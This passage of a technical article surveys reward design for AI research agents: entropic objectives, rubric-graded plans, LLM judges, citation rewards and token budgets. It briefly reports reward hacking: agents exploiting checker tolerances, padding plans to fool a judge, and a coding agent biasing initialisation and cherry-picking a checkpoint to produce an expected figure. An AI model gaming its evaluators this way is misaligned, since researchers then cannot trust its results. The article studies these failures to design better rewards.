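Q(s) is the best reward the model has reached by modifying s, or the reward of s itself if the model has not yet modified it. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive, and R_max − R_min is the range of rewards in the archive. T counts all the starting solutions used so far, and n(s) counts how often the system has built on s or its descendants. The constant c is set to 1. The second term shrinks as n(s) grows, which directs the search towards neglected solutions.

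The rule comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, but TTT-Discover uses the maximum result where AlphaZero uses the mean. The maximum suits discovery because a starting point that leads to one record and 63 failures is a good one. To keep some variety, TTT-Discover doesn't start from a solution and its ancestor in the same batch.

Each run has 50 training steps. At each step the model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, makes 64 attempts from each of eight starting solutions, for a total of 25,600 attempts over the run. A run costs about $500.

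Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The task was to write a kernel that runs triangular matrix multiplication, a core operation in AlphaFold, on an H100 graphics processor. The best human entry took 1371 microseconds.

| Training | Starting solution | Best runtime (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adaptive β | Rule above | 1203 |
| Entropic, β fixed at 2 | Rule above | 1484 |
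| Average reward | Rule above | 1986 |
| None | Rule above | 2061 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | Usually the best so far | 1329 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | Always from scratch | 5274 |
| None | Always from scratch | 5352 |

Reusing solutions made the largest difference. Even the full entropic objective barely reduced the runtime without it. When solutions were reused, training on the average reward was barely better than not training, while the entropic objective cut the runtime by about 40%. This is good evidence for the entropic objective on this task, but it comes from a single kernel and apparently one run per row.

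### What TTT-Discover found

The best-of-25,600 column below gives the same model the same number of attempts, with no training and no reuse.

| Task | Best human result | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation bound (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation bound (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
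| Kernel on an A100, µs | 4531 | 9220 | 2198 |
| Kernel on an H100, µs | 1371 | 5390 | 1161 |
| AtCoder geometry contest, points | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Denoising single-cell data, score | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The kernels are the most impressive result. On the A100, TTT-Discover's winning kernel took less than half as long as the best human entry, although the reward was based only on H100 timings. Repeated sampling produced much slower kernels. The competition's organisers judged that the agent used a similar strategy to the best human entries but executed it better, mainly by merging operations to reduce memory traffic. They added that its use of 16-bit numbers was within the rules but could cause numerical instability in full workloads. In a second kernel competition, TTT-Discover did not significantly beat the top human entry.

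The Erdős result needs more caution. In 1955, Paul Erdős asked how to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that no difference between a member of one and a member of the other occurs too often. For large n, the most common difference must occur at least cn times, and mathematicians want to know c. Any explicit construction gives an upper bound on c. TTT-Discover's construction, an asymmetric function with 600 steps, improved on AlphaEvolve's bound by 16 times as much as AlphaEvolve had improved on the human one. But plain sampling had also beaten AlphaEvolve's bound. The table in *Erdős minimum overlap constant* gives 0.379005 as the best lower bound, so the new result closed only about 2.5% of the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds.

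Later results beat both of TTT-Discover's mathematical records before the end of the year. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) lists a later Erdős bound of 0.380871 from the company Together AI, and in October 2026 another group reached 0.380862 and improved the first autocorrelation bound to 1.502745. TTT-Discover never held the record for the second autocorrelation bound, because AlphaEvolve had already reached 0.9610. The kernel and AtCoder competitions had ended before TTT-Discover entered, so those results compare it with past entrants.

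### Training or memory

ThetaEvolve (Wang et al., ICML 2026) also trains a model on the problem it is trying to solve, but uses GRPO and the scaled scores described above. With a model of only 8 billion parameters, it slightly improved the best known packing of 26 circles in a square. Wang and colleagues found that training the model worked better than searching with its weights frozen, and that a model trained on one problem also made faster progress on others.

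Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran TTT-Discover with an 8-billion-parameter model similar to ThetaEvolve's and fewer attempts. TTT-Discover reached 1.50525 on the first autocorrelation problem, against ThetaEvolve's 1.50681, and 0.9472 on the second, against 0.9468. They credit the entropic objective and their rule for reusing solutions. Both changed at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects, and the difference on the second problem is very small.

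The October result raises the question of whether to train at all. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept TTT-Discover's search and scoring but froze the model's weights. Every few steps, the model writes down practical lessons from its failures and the ideas behind its successes, and later prompts include these notes. This method beat TTT-Discover's published scores on all three mathematical problems they tried in that system. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it used 83–85% less computation. Combining notes with training worked worse than notes alone.

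These experiments weaken the case for updating weights more than the case for rewarding records, because a search with frozen weights also keeps its best solutions and builds on them. They cover only mathematical constructions, not kernels, where training helped TTT-Discover most. The margins are also small. On the Erdős problem, Liu and colleagues got 0.380945 from the frozen search without notes, which is worse than the 0.380906 that Yuksekgonul and colleagues got by sampling from scratch. Since adding a search procedure appeared to make the result worse here, some of the other differences in the fifth decimal place are probably luck.

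### When the outlier is an error

An objective that favours outliers also favours scoring errors. In the four-kernel example, suppose a timing fault records one of the 2000-microsecond kernels at 1000, making the rewards 0, 0.5, 0.526 and 1. GRPO gives the faulty measurement an advantage of +1.39 and the genuine record +0.06. The entropic objective with β = 50 gives the faulty measurement +3.00 and everything else −1.00, so training makes the genuine record less likely. Adjusting β lowers it to about 4.3, but the faulty measurement still gets +2.16 and the genuine record −0.58.

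Small timing errors matter too, because β rises until the weights are equally concentrated, however small the differences between attempts. If a group of kernels differs only by timing noise, training reinforces the lucky ones at full strength. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a similar effect. Choosing the best of many attempts also favors lucky timings. If 25,600 kernels were equally fast and the timing errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, the luckiest would appear about 4% faster than it was. Measuring the winner again removes this bias, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues either submitted their final kernels to the official leaderboard or timed them ten more times.

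In mathematics, the usual problem is how much error the checker tolerates. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, allows circles to overlap by up to a millionth. Wang and colleagues used its checker for their circle packing, then showed that their solution would still beat AlphaEvolve's after shrinking every circle to remove the overlap. Their lead over another system, ShinkaEvolve, was only 0.00000025, about a hundredth of the amount by which that shrinking reduces their score, so the two can be ranked only if both are checked by the same rule. Wang and colleagues also found several typos in AlphaEvolve's evaluator for another problem, and correcting them made the old and new bounds impossible to compare.

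An invalid entry can occasionally help agents reach a real record. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents compete on open problems. One of these is to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions, where the record was 593. In April 2026 an agent submitted an arrangement that scored far better, but its spheres overlapped very slightly. Other agents spent hours refining it, while the organisers raised the checker's precision overnight beyond that of ordinary computer arithmetic. Three days after the first submission, the agents had a valid arrangement of 604 spheres. The platform also requires a minimum improvement before an entry can take first place, so that rounding errors don't count as progress.

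Pursuing high scores too hard can also narrow the search and discard weaker solutions that could lead to better ones. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu et al., 2026) compares TTT-Discover with a version that adds a bonus for exploration. In the last stage of training on the Erdős problem, programs from the original scored 331 on a measure of code diversity, against 411 with the bonus. Averaged over three runs, the bonus also improved results on five of six mathematical problems. This improvement suggests that the original search was settling too early, although different code does not always contain different ideas.

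## Rewarding research that no test can check

A program can time a kernel in seconds, but no comparable test exists for a plan to study a disease or an idea for a new line of research. Carrying out one plan might take years, and a training run needs thousands of scores. The usual substitute is a language model that marks the work against a rubric, a list of criteria that good work should meet. The reward is the share of criteria met. This works only if the rubric contains the right criteria and the model accurately judges whether the work meets them.

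### Extracting rubrics from papers

Experts can write rubrics by hand, but not thousands of them. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) extracted them from published papers instead. A language model reads a paper and picks out up to three insights. For each insight, it writes a research goal that describes the problem as it stood before anyone had solved it, and 15 criteria that a good plan should meet. A second model cuts the 15 criteria to 10 and keeps the best goal from each paper. Machine learning papers supplied 6,872 training goals, and the researchers built similar collections from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

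The model in training, Qwen3-30B, is given only the goal and writes a plan. A frozen copy of the model from before training grades the plan using the rubric and a summary of the paper's own solution. A model can usefully grade its own work because checking is easier than planning. For example, it is much easier to check whether a plan deals with a factor named in the rubric than to think of every factor that might distort an experiment's results.

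The judge also applies seven general guidelines, which require, for example, that a plan be specific, justified and no more expensive than necessary. For each criterion, it lists any guidelines that the relevant part of the plan breaks, and the criterion counts as met only if that part breaks none. The judge was too lenient at first, so the researchers told it to write down the plan's weaknesses before marking.

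Both the criteria and the guidelines mattered. When Goel and colleagues trained a smaller model with both, the share of criteria its plans met rose from 12.0% to 29.7%, as judged by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The share reached 20.9% with only the general guidelines and 19.8% with only the paper's criteria. Training the model to imitate summaries of the papers' solutions lowered the share to 3.4%, because the model picked up their style but lost the content.

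A rubric drawn from a finished paper probably favours that paper's approach. One goal in the collection is to find a way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some of the rubric's criteria restate the goal, for example that the method should be automatic. Others require trial and error, a way of keeping the exploration diverse, and a stopping rule that compares successive versions of the documentation. These look like features of one solution, so a good plan that used a different approach would lose marks.

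Rubrics can also fail to match the question, since a model that writes criteria for an existing question may leave out something important or add a requirement that isn't in the question. For agents that search documents and write reports, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, instead gather evidence on a topic first, then write both the question and the criteria from it. Their reward gives the rubric half the weight and divides the rest among format, citations and use of search. Because these parts are added together, a tidy report with good citations could in principle earn 0.5 without meeting any of the criteria.

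### Longer and longer plans

In early experiments, Goel and colleagues found that training made the plans much longer. A longer plan is more likely to touch on each criterion, and language models also tend to prefer longer text when they act as judges. The researchers therefore limited each plan to 750 words and used the reward

R = (criteria met / total criteria) − P

where P is 1 if the plan is too long or lacks the required markers, and 0 otherwise. The first term can never exceed 1, so an overlong plan can never score above zero. The model may still reason at any length before it writes the plan.

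The 750-word limit stops the plans from growing, but the model can still fill them with whatever raises the judge's score. As training went on, the plans gained superfluous details, and Goel and colleagues suspect that these led the frozen copy to overrate the plans.

### What experts and stronger judges thought

At the end of the project, 25 machine learning experts compared a model's plans from before and after it was trained. Three experts assessed the plans for each of 100 goals, spending 45 minutes per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. Its plans scored an average of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's plans. The experts also rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan.

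The experts thought the trained model's plans met the requirements better (77% of comparisons), tested the hypotheses more soundly (73%) and would lead to better results (73%). But they judged the plans clearer to carry out in only 44% of comparisons and more feasible in only 36%. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study shows how good they look to experts, which is what matters most if a researcher is going to revise the plan anyway.

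The loss of feasibility matches a weakness in the training judge. During training, the frozen copy gave the plans rising marks for saving cost and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4, which played no part in the reward, gave them falling ones. After about step 120, the frozen copy's overall marks also kept rising, but Claude's no longer rose with them. This is over-optimisation, which means training past the point where a higher proxy reward still means better work. The researchers used the model from step 100. They had also switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, which raised the smaller model's score from 23.3% to 29.7% but removed one safeguard against over-optimisation.

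Using a stronger judge to decide when to stop is sensible, but stronger judges disagree with each other. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the majority of experts and how often it preferred the trained model's plans. Cohen's κ (kappa) measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | κ | Prefers trained: machine learning | Prefers trained: preprints | Prefers trained: medicine |
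|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75% | 0.44 | 62% | 56% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 0.27 | 80% | 65% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 0.08 | 52% | 29% | 29% |

The researchers chose the stopping point by having Claude grade plans against rubrics. When Claude instead had to choose between two plans, it agreed with the experts about as often as random guessing would. The experts saw only plans from step 100, so there is no direct evidence about whether they would have noticed a decline after step 120.

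The disagreement matters more outside machine learning, where there was no expert study. Goel and colleagues report that training improved medical plans when three frontier models graded them against rubrics. But when the same three models simply chose the better plan, Claude preferred the untrained model's plan in about 71% of medical comparisons. The evidence that training helped is fairly good for machine learning plans, but for medical plans it depends on which judge one believes.

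### Scoring the answer separately

Some questions need a long explanation but still have a right answer, and a plain rubric average can score a well-explained wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose a chemistry question has 14 criteria of equal weight. A long response that meets 12 of them but reaches the wrong conclusion scores 0.86, while a short response that meets eight and gets the answer right scores 0.57, so training would favour the long, incorrect response.

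Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, add a separate check on the final answer:

R = (w_ans · j_ans + Σ wᵢjᵢ) / (w_ans + Σ wᵢ)

Here j_ans is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, jᵢ is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and the w's are weights. If the answer in the example has a weight of 14, the wrong response scores 0.43 and the right one scores 0.79.

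This is still a weighted average, not a validity gate, so a wrong answer earns some reward. A wrong answer is guaranteed to score below every right answer only if w_ans is greater than the weights of all the criteria combined. A gate would be simpler, but the model would learn nothing from a hard question that every attempt got wrong.

Chen and colleagues compared several rewards on open-ended science questions, using criteria written by OpenAI's o3. The scores below are for two versions of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

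| Reward | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 47.5 | 16.3 |
| One right-or-wrong verdict from a model | 42.7 | 9.8 |
| Weighted average of criteria | 48.7 | 18.7 |
| Criteria plus a separate answer check | 50.8 | 23.6 |

The single verdict made the model worse than before, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking. The weighted average helped a little but encouraged overly long responses that earned partial credit. The separate answer check gave the best result, and most of its advantage came on the open-ended questions.

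### Judging replications

A replication is easier to judge than a plan because the agent has run something. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, built 310 replication tasks, called Replica, from 100 well-known papers. In each task, the agent gets an hour, a seventh of a graphics processor, and a paper with one results figure removed. It has to run the experiment, usually on a smaller scale, and draw its own version of the figure. The researchers trained Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters, on 242 of the tasks. Faraday can hand programming work to Codex, OpenAI's much larger coding agent.

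A reward that only compared the new figure with the original would be easy to exploit, since an agent that knows what the paper claims can draw the expected curve. The judge therefore gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria and averages them:

- how closely the figure matches the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
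- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether it followed instructions and avoided cheating

Another model writes a detailed version of this rubric for each task without seeing the original figure, which keeps the rubric from focusing on axis ranges and exact values. The agent never sees the rubric. The judge, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, does see the original figure. It has ten minutes in the agent's workspace to read the code and the record of the work and, optionally, rerun the code.

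Access to the code matters when two agents produce similar figures by different means. In one task, from a 2002 paper, a neural network learns to produce precisely timed signals. When training failed at first, Codex working alone chose starting values that pushed the network towards the desired behaviour, then selected a saved version that showed the expected result. In Faraday's attempt, the coding tool tried to set up the network by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly.

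Because the scores are averaged, an agent that scores zero for cheating could in principle still get 0.8 overall. A validity gate would prevent this. The reward also assumes that the original result was right. If it was wrong, an honest agent that failed to reproduce it would lose marks for both the figure and the claim. Falck and colleagues say that they have largely avoided this problem by using well-regarded papers, but that a larger collection would need judges that can recognise results that don't replicate.

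### Noise in the judge

A language model can give the same work different scores on different readings. During the later stages of training, Falck and colleagues averaged three judgements of each attempt. If the errors are independent, averaging m judgements divides the variance of the error by m. Suppose that the variance in true quality within a group of attempts equals the error variance of one judgement. Noise then accounts for half of the variance in the rewards with one judgement, a quarter with three and a ninth with eight. Falck and colleagues found that three judgements with a task-specific rubric were about as reliable as eight with a general prompt.

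Averaging a judge's scores removes only the errors that change from one reading to the next. If the judge scores confident write-ups too highly every time, the average of a hundred scores will also be too high.

To test the judge against people, 19 researchers with completed or ongoing PhDs ranked six attempts at each of several tasks. Kendall's τ (tau) measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column converts τ into the share of pairs put in the same order, assuming no ties.

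| Comparison | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge with itself | 0.66 | 83% |
| General-prompt judge with itself | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two human experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge with experts | 0.19 | 60% |
| General-prompt judge with experts | 0.15 | 58% |

These figures come from ten tasks that Falck and colleagues chose because the two judges disagreed about them, so agreement on ordinary tasks may well be higher. When the two judges disagreed about a pair of attempts, the experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance (p = 0.11).

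The agreement of 0.66 shows that the rubric judge is consistent, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. Its agreement with experts is only 0.19. Two experts agree with each other at 0.30, and a good judge could exceed even that. Suppose each expert's ranking combines a shared view with some personal noise. A judge that captured the shared view perfectly would agree with individual experts at about 0.47 if the noise follows a bell curve. The rubric judge falls well short of that, so it either misses part of the shared view or adds biases of its own.

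Weak agreement can still be enough for training. A judge that orders 60% of pairs correctly will improve the agent over thousands of comparisons, as long as its mistakes are random. If the mistakes share a cause that the agent can influence, such as the tone of the write-up, the agent will learn to exploit it. An accuracy of 60% is too low to rely on for deciding which of two particular replications is better, or whether one agent beats another by a few points.

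The rubric judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and on 60% of held-out tasks from papers that apply AI to science. But the same kind of judge supplied the training reward, so Faraday's scores could also have risen because it learned to exploit the judge.

A second human study provides a partial check. Experts ranked attempts by Faraday, Claude and Codex without knowing which was which, and put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings, compared with about 14 expected by chance. However, the study included only Faraday attempts that the judge had already rated at least 0.2 above both rivals. It therefore shows that experts usually agree with the judge when the judge rates Faraday far ahead. As Falck and colleagues acknowledge, the study can't show whether experts prefer Faraday on average.

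### Credit for each step

An hour of research contains many turns, each a round of reasoning and tool use. Standard GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a good attempt reinforces its wasted hours along with its best decisions. Falck and colleagues asked the judge to spread the credit unevenly. It gives each turn k a weight uₖ, which the program rescales so that

Σ uₖnₖ = Σ nₖ

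where nₖ is the number of tokens in the turn. Training multiplies each token's advantage by the weight of its turn. Suppose an attempt has an advantage of +1 and three turns of 100, 300 and 600 tokens. Weights of 4, 1 and 0.5 satisfy the rule, since 400 + 300 + 300 = 1,000. Tokens in the first turn then get an advantage of +4 and those in the last get +0.5, but the total is the same as before. If the attempt was worse than average, the signs reverse and the first turn takes most of the blame, so the judge needs to give the high weights to the mistakes.

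The judge put more weight on early and middle turns and on turns that handed work to Codex. When the researchers removed the weights late in training, the reward collapsed after about 50 steps, while it continued to rise in a run that kept the weights. This was a single comparison, but the difference was large.

Another method rewards progress directly. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that searches the web and writes reports. For each rubric item, a judge keeps a list of the evidence the agent has found so far, and each step earns credit only for the evidence it adds. Reading a second page with the same facts earns nothing, so the agent can't collect the same bonus repeatedly, the way the bicycle agent did by riding in circles. It can still earn credit for evidence it never uses in the report, which is one reason to keep a reward for the report itself. Combining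 the two rewards gave an average score of 61.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for the report reward alone.

### Citations as a reward

Even a rubric is hard to write for research ideas. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, use the scientific community's reaction instead. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had clearly more citations than the other, and trained a judge to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter version from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. It also reached 83.1% on papers published after the period its training data covered.

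A smaller version of this judge then supplied the reward for a second model, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. The model proposes a group of G ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is its win rate:

rᵢ = (number of wins) / (G − 1)

With four ideas, the rewards might be 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Comparing two ideas is easier than scoring one out of ten, and the rewards usually differ even when all the ideas are mediocre. But the average reward in every group is exactly 0.5, because each comparison has one winner. Checking whether the ideas are getting better therefore requires a separate test.

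In Tong and colleagues' test, three frontier models voted on which of two ideas had more potential. They preferred the trained model's idea to the original model's 81.5% of the time, compared with 73.0% when an ordinary model without citation training supplied the reward. Most of the gain over 50% therefore came from using a language model's opinion as the reward, and the citation training added the rest. Nobody tried out the ideas. The citation-trained judge had learned from abstracts of finished papers, but here it scored abstracts describing work that nobody had done, so an idea could win because its abstract promised more.

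Citations partly measure popularity. Papers attract them because their authors are famous, their topic is fashionable or their field is large, and some important papers wait years for recognition. Tong and colleagues remove some of this bias by matching papers by field and date. Training on citations still improved the judge's accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points in tests that matched papers by author and institution or by topic. The judge also predicted with 88.5% accuracy which of two conference submissions had higher peer-review scores.

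However, the judge was almost as good (86.3%) at predicting which of two papers had received more attention online. This suggests that it learned what people notice, which overlaps with scientific value but also includes fashion. The judge may be good enough to sort a long list of ideas for a person to read. But using its preferences as a reward encourages an agent to propose whatever the field is already excited about, and an idea that the field undervalues would lose most of its comparisons.

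Citations also average the preferences of researchers who value different things. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to make 15 comparisons each between proposals. Some had opposite preferences about the same pair, especially when each proposal was stronger on a different criterion. The paper's system therefore scores every proposal on six shared criteria, such as novelty, generality and depth, and learns how each person weighs them. If experts in other fields differ in the same way, some of the disagreement between Faraday's human judges reflects different values, and a more accurate judge would not remove it.

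## Charging for resources and paying in them

The rewards described so far mostly score a result and ignore the resources used to produce it, although one of the five criteria in Replica's rubric was how well the agent used its computing budget. If using more tokens doesn't lower the reward, training favours any extra reasoning that makes success even slightly more likely. A designer who has to pay for tokens or laboratory time needs a reward that reflects the cost. Resources can also be the reward, so that the agent earns money or computing time for good work.

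### One price for every task

Suppose an agent can make a short attempt at a task, using 2,000 tokens, or a long one, using 20,000. On an easy task, short attempts succeed 60% of the time and long ones 90%. On a hard task, the rates are 5% and 25%. A success adds 1 to the reward and every thousand tokens subtracts 0.015, so the token penalty is 0.03 for a short attempt and 0.30 for a long one.

The long attempt earns more on average than the short one on the easy task (0.60 against 0.57) but less on the hard task (−0.05 against 0.02). Training would therefore teach the agent to work hard on the easy task and give up quickly on the hard one, even though extra effort there makes success five times as likely. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) lists a "Difficulty-Penalty Mismatch" among the reasons a length penalty often lowers accuracy.

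If every success is worth the same, the agent is right to use the extra 18,000 tokens on the easy task, where they add 0.30 successes, rather than on the hard one, where they add only 0.20. But a designer usually values success on a hard task more. If solving the hard task were worth 3, the long attempt would earn 0.45 and the short one 0.12.

*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) points out that a fixed price per token also stops the agent before its accuracy peaks. If accuracy rises with length L and then levels off, a reward of accuracy minus λL is highest where one more token adds exactly λ to accuracy, which is always before the peak. Stopping there is right when tokens cost money, and is a fault only if the designer wanted to remove waste without losing accuracy.

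### Other ways to charge

The table gives the average score of each attempt under several schemes. The last row is for an agent that makes equal numbers of short and long attempts, and so solves the easy task 75% of the time and the hard one 15%.

| Scheme | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 0.015 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Hard budget of 10,000 tokens | 0.60 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
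| Successes per 1,000 tokens | 0.30 | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| Price of 0.03, charged only on successes | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Price of 0.03 × solve rate | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

A hard budget suits a real limit, such as an hour on a machine. Below the limit, it gives the agent no reason to be brief unless several tasks share the budget. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) gives a model three problems and 5,120 tokens for all of them. Tokens within the budget aren't penalized, but a rambling answer to the first problem can leave too few to finish the last. This worked better than explicit length penalties, and the model stayed brief when it later faced one problem at a time. However, a shared budget alone doesn't stop an agent from neglecting hard tasks. With 22,000 tokens for one easy and one hard task, the agent has room for one long attempt. Using it on the easy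 task solves 0.95 tasks on average, compared with 0.85 for using it on the hard one.

Dividing successes by tokens favours short attempts everywhere, especially very short ones. A 100-token guess that is right 4% of the time would score 0.4, higher than anything in that row. The ratio makes more sense when the agent can try again and a checker can recognise a success. Ten short attempts at the hard task use as many tokens as one long attempt, and at least one would succeed 40% of the time if the attempts were independent. They usually aren't, because every short attempt will fail if the problem needs long reasoning.

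If the reward penalizes resource use only when the agent succeeds, a correct answer scores 1 minus the penalty and a wrong answer scores 0. At a penalty rate of 0.03, the agent learns to make short attempts at the easy task and long attempts at the hard one, because long attempts at the hard task usually fail and failures carry no penalty. The drawback is that an agent with no chance of succeeding can also run to the limit without penalty. The rate must also be low enough for the longest correct answer to score above zero.

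The last scheme lowers the penalty per token on tasks the agent rarely solves. In *Just Enough Thinking*, Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025) estimated the solve rate from several attempts at each problem and scaled the penalty to match. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way used 50% fewer tokens without a significant loss of accuracy, and it did better on the hardest problems than models trained with a uniform penalty or a fixed budget. Because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, halving the penalty on a task has the same effect there as doubling the reward for solving it. The method therefore amounts to giving rare successes a larger reward.

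A low solve rate can also mean that a task is impossible or its tests are broken, and then the agent gets the lowest penalty per token where tokens are certain to be wasted. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) limits this waste by lowering the penalty only for correct answers. Wrong answers are penalized at a fixed rate, and an attempt that hits the maximum length without finishing always gets the full penalty.

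### Training models to keep to a length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow a target length given in the prompt. The reward was

R = C − 0.0003 × |target − length|

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3 in either direction, so a model that finishes early has a reason to pad its answer. *BudgetThinker* (2025) softens this by charging less for falling short than for running over. Aggarwal and Welleck's second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum:

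R = C × clip(α(target − length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

Here α sets how quickly the reward changes with length, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the target length earns 0.5, a shorter correct one earns more, and a wrong answer earns nothing at any length.

L1-Max averaged 47.8% on four mathematics benchmarks with 816 tokens per answer. GPT-4o, a much larger model without training in long reasoning, got 45.6% with 840. An earlier method, S1, controlled length by cutting the reasoning off or inserting "Wait" to prolong it. At targets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the L1 models were 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than S1. The version trained to hit exact lengths missed its targets by about 3% on average in mathematics, but by 20–40% in subjects outside its training.

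Companies have used similar rewards on larger models. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the Korean company Naver trained its model with the exact-length reward for about 300 steps and then with the maximum-length reward for about 100. When training the model described in *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company Moonshot also waited until late to push for shorter responses. According to a blog post by morluto, the researchers finished ordinary training first and chose a saved copy that balanced performance against length. They then trained that copy with a stronger length penalty and a much shorter maximum response. The full-length model scored 77.5% on AIME, and the short-answer version still comfortably beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

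Delaying the length penalty makes sense, because a model that is penalised before it can solve a problem may never find the solution. *Not All Tokens Matter* goes further and rewards length early in training. Compression also has a limit. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model could shorten its reasoning by 90% on simple school problems and still answer correctly, but that accuracy collapses once answers fall below the length a model needs.

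### Letting the price find its own level

A designer often knows the budget but not the price that would keep the agent within it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, let the training program find the price. With a budget of B tokens, each answer earns

R = C − λ × max((length − B) / B, 0)

and after each batch the program updates the price:

λ ← λ + η × (average length / B − 1)

The step size η is small, for example 0.002. The Lagrange multiplier λ rises when answers run over budget on average and falls towards zero when they run under. At zero, training is ordinary GRPO. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and λ at 0.3, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens is 50% over budget and earns a reward of 0.85.

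To keep this stable, answers within the budget receive no penalty, and the penalty rate λ has an upper limit. When the researchers let the penalty become a bonus for answers under budget, the model's answers collapsed early in training to extremely short, useless ones. The limit on λ is needed because at λ = 3, the correct 3,000-token answer would score −0.5, less than a short wrong one. The researchers cap λ at B / (maximum length − B), where a correct answer of the maximum length still scores zero.

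They tested the method on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Aggarwal and Welleck had started from. The averages cover four mathematics benchmarks. The original model used the most tokens on AIME and the fewest on MATH.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 51.1% | 5,176 | 38.8% | 85.9% |
| GRPO, no charge for length | 48.4% | 3,484 | 29.6% | 85.3% |
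| Fixed penalty | 47.2% | 3,277 | 32.7% | 82.0% |
| L1-Max | 45.4% | 2,231 | 25.1% | 83.5% |
| LACONIC, budget 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 | 34.8% | 85.6% |
| LACONIC, budget 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 | 28.1% | 83.8% |

The adjustable length penalty produced more accurate and shorter answers than the fixed one. But some of the shortening didn't come from the penalty. Training cut answers off at 4,000 tokens, and GRPO with no length penalty also shortened them by a third.

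Tightening the budget from 2,000 to 1,000 tokens lowered the score by 6.7 points on AIME and 1.9 on MATH. The worked example predicts this pattern, since the penalty per token is the same for every problem and AIME problems need the most tokens. AIME has only 30 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. Liu, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a single average budget may not suit every prompt, and they trained only on mathematics.

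### Budgets for agents that use tools

An agent that searches the web spends money on searches as well as tokens. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, add the two together:

total cost = cost of tokens + Σ (calls to each tool × price per call)

They limited how many times agents could call a search tool and a page-reading tool, and tested them on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. A standard agent was not told its budget. Another version had a "Budget Tracker", which showed after every call how much of the budget was used and how much was left. The results below are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the last column divides cost by accuracy.

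| Agent | Calls allowed per tool | Accuracy | Searches made | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| Standard | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ | 76¢ |
| Standard | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| With Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

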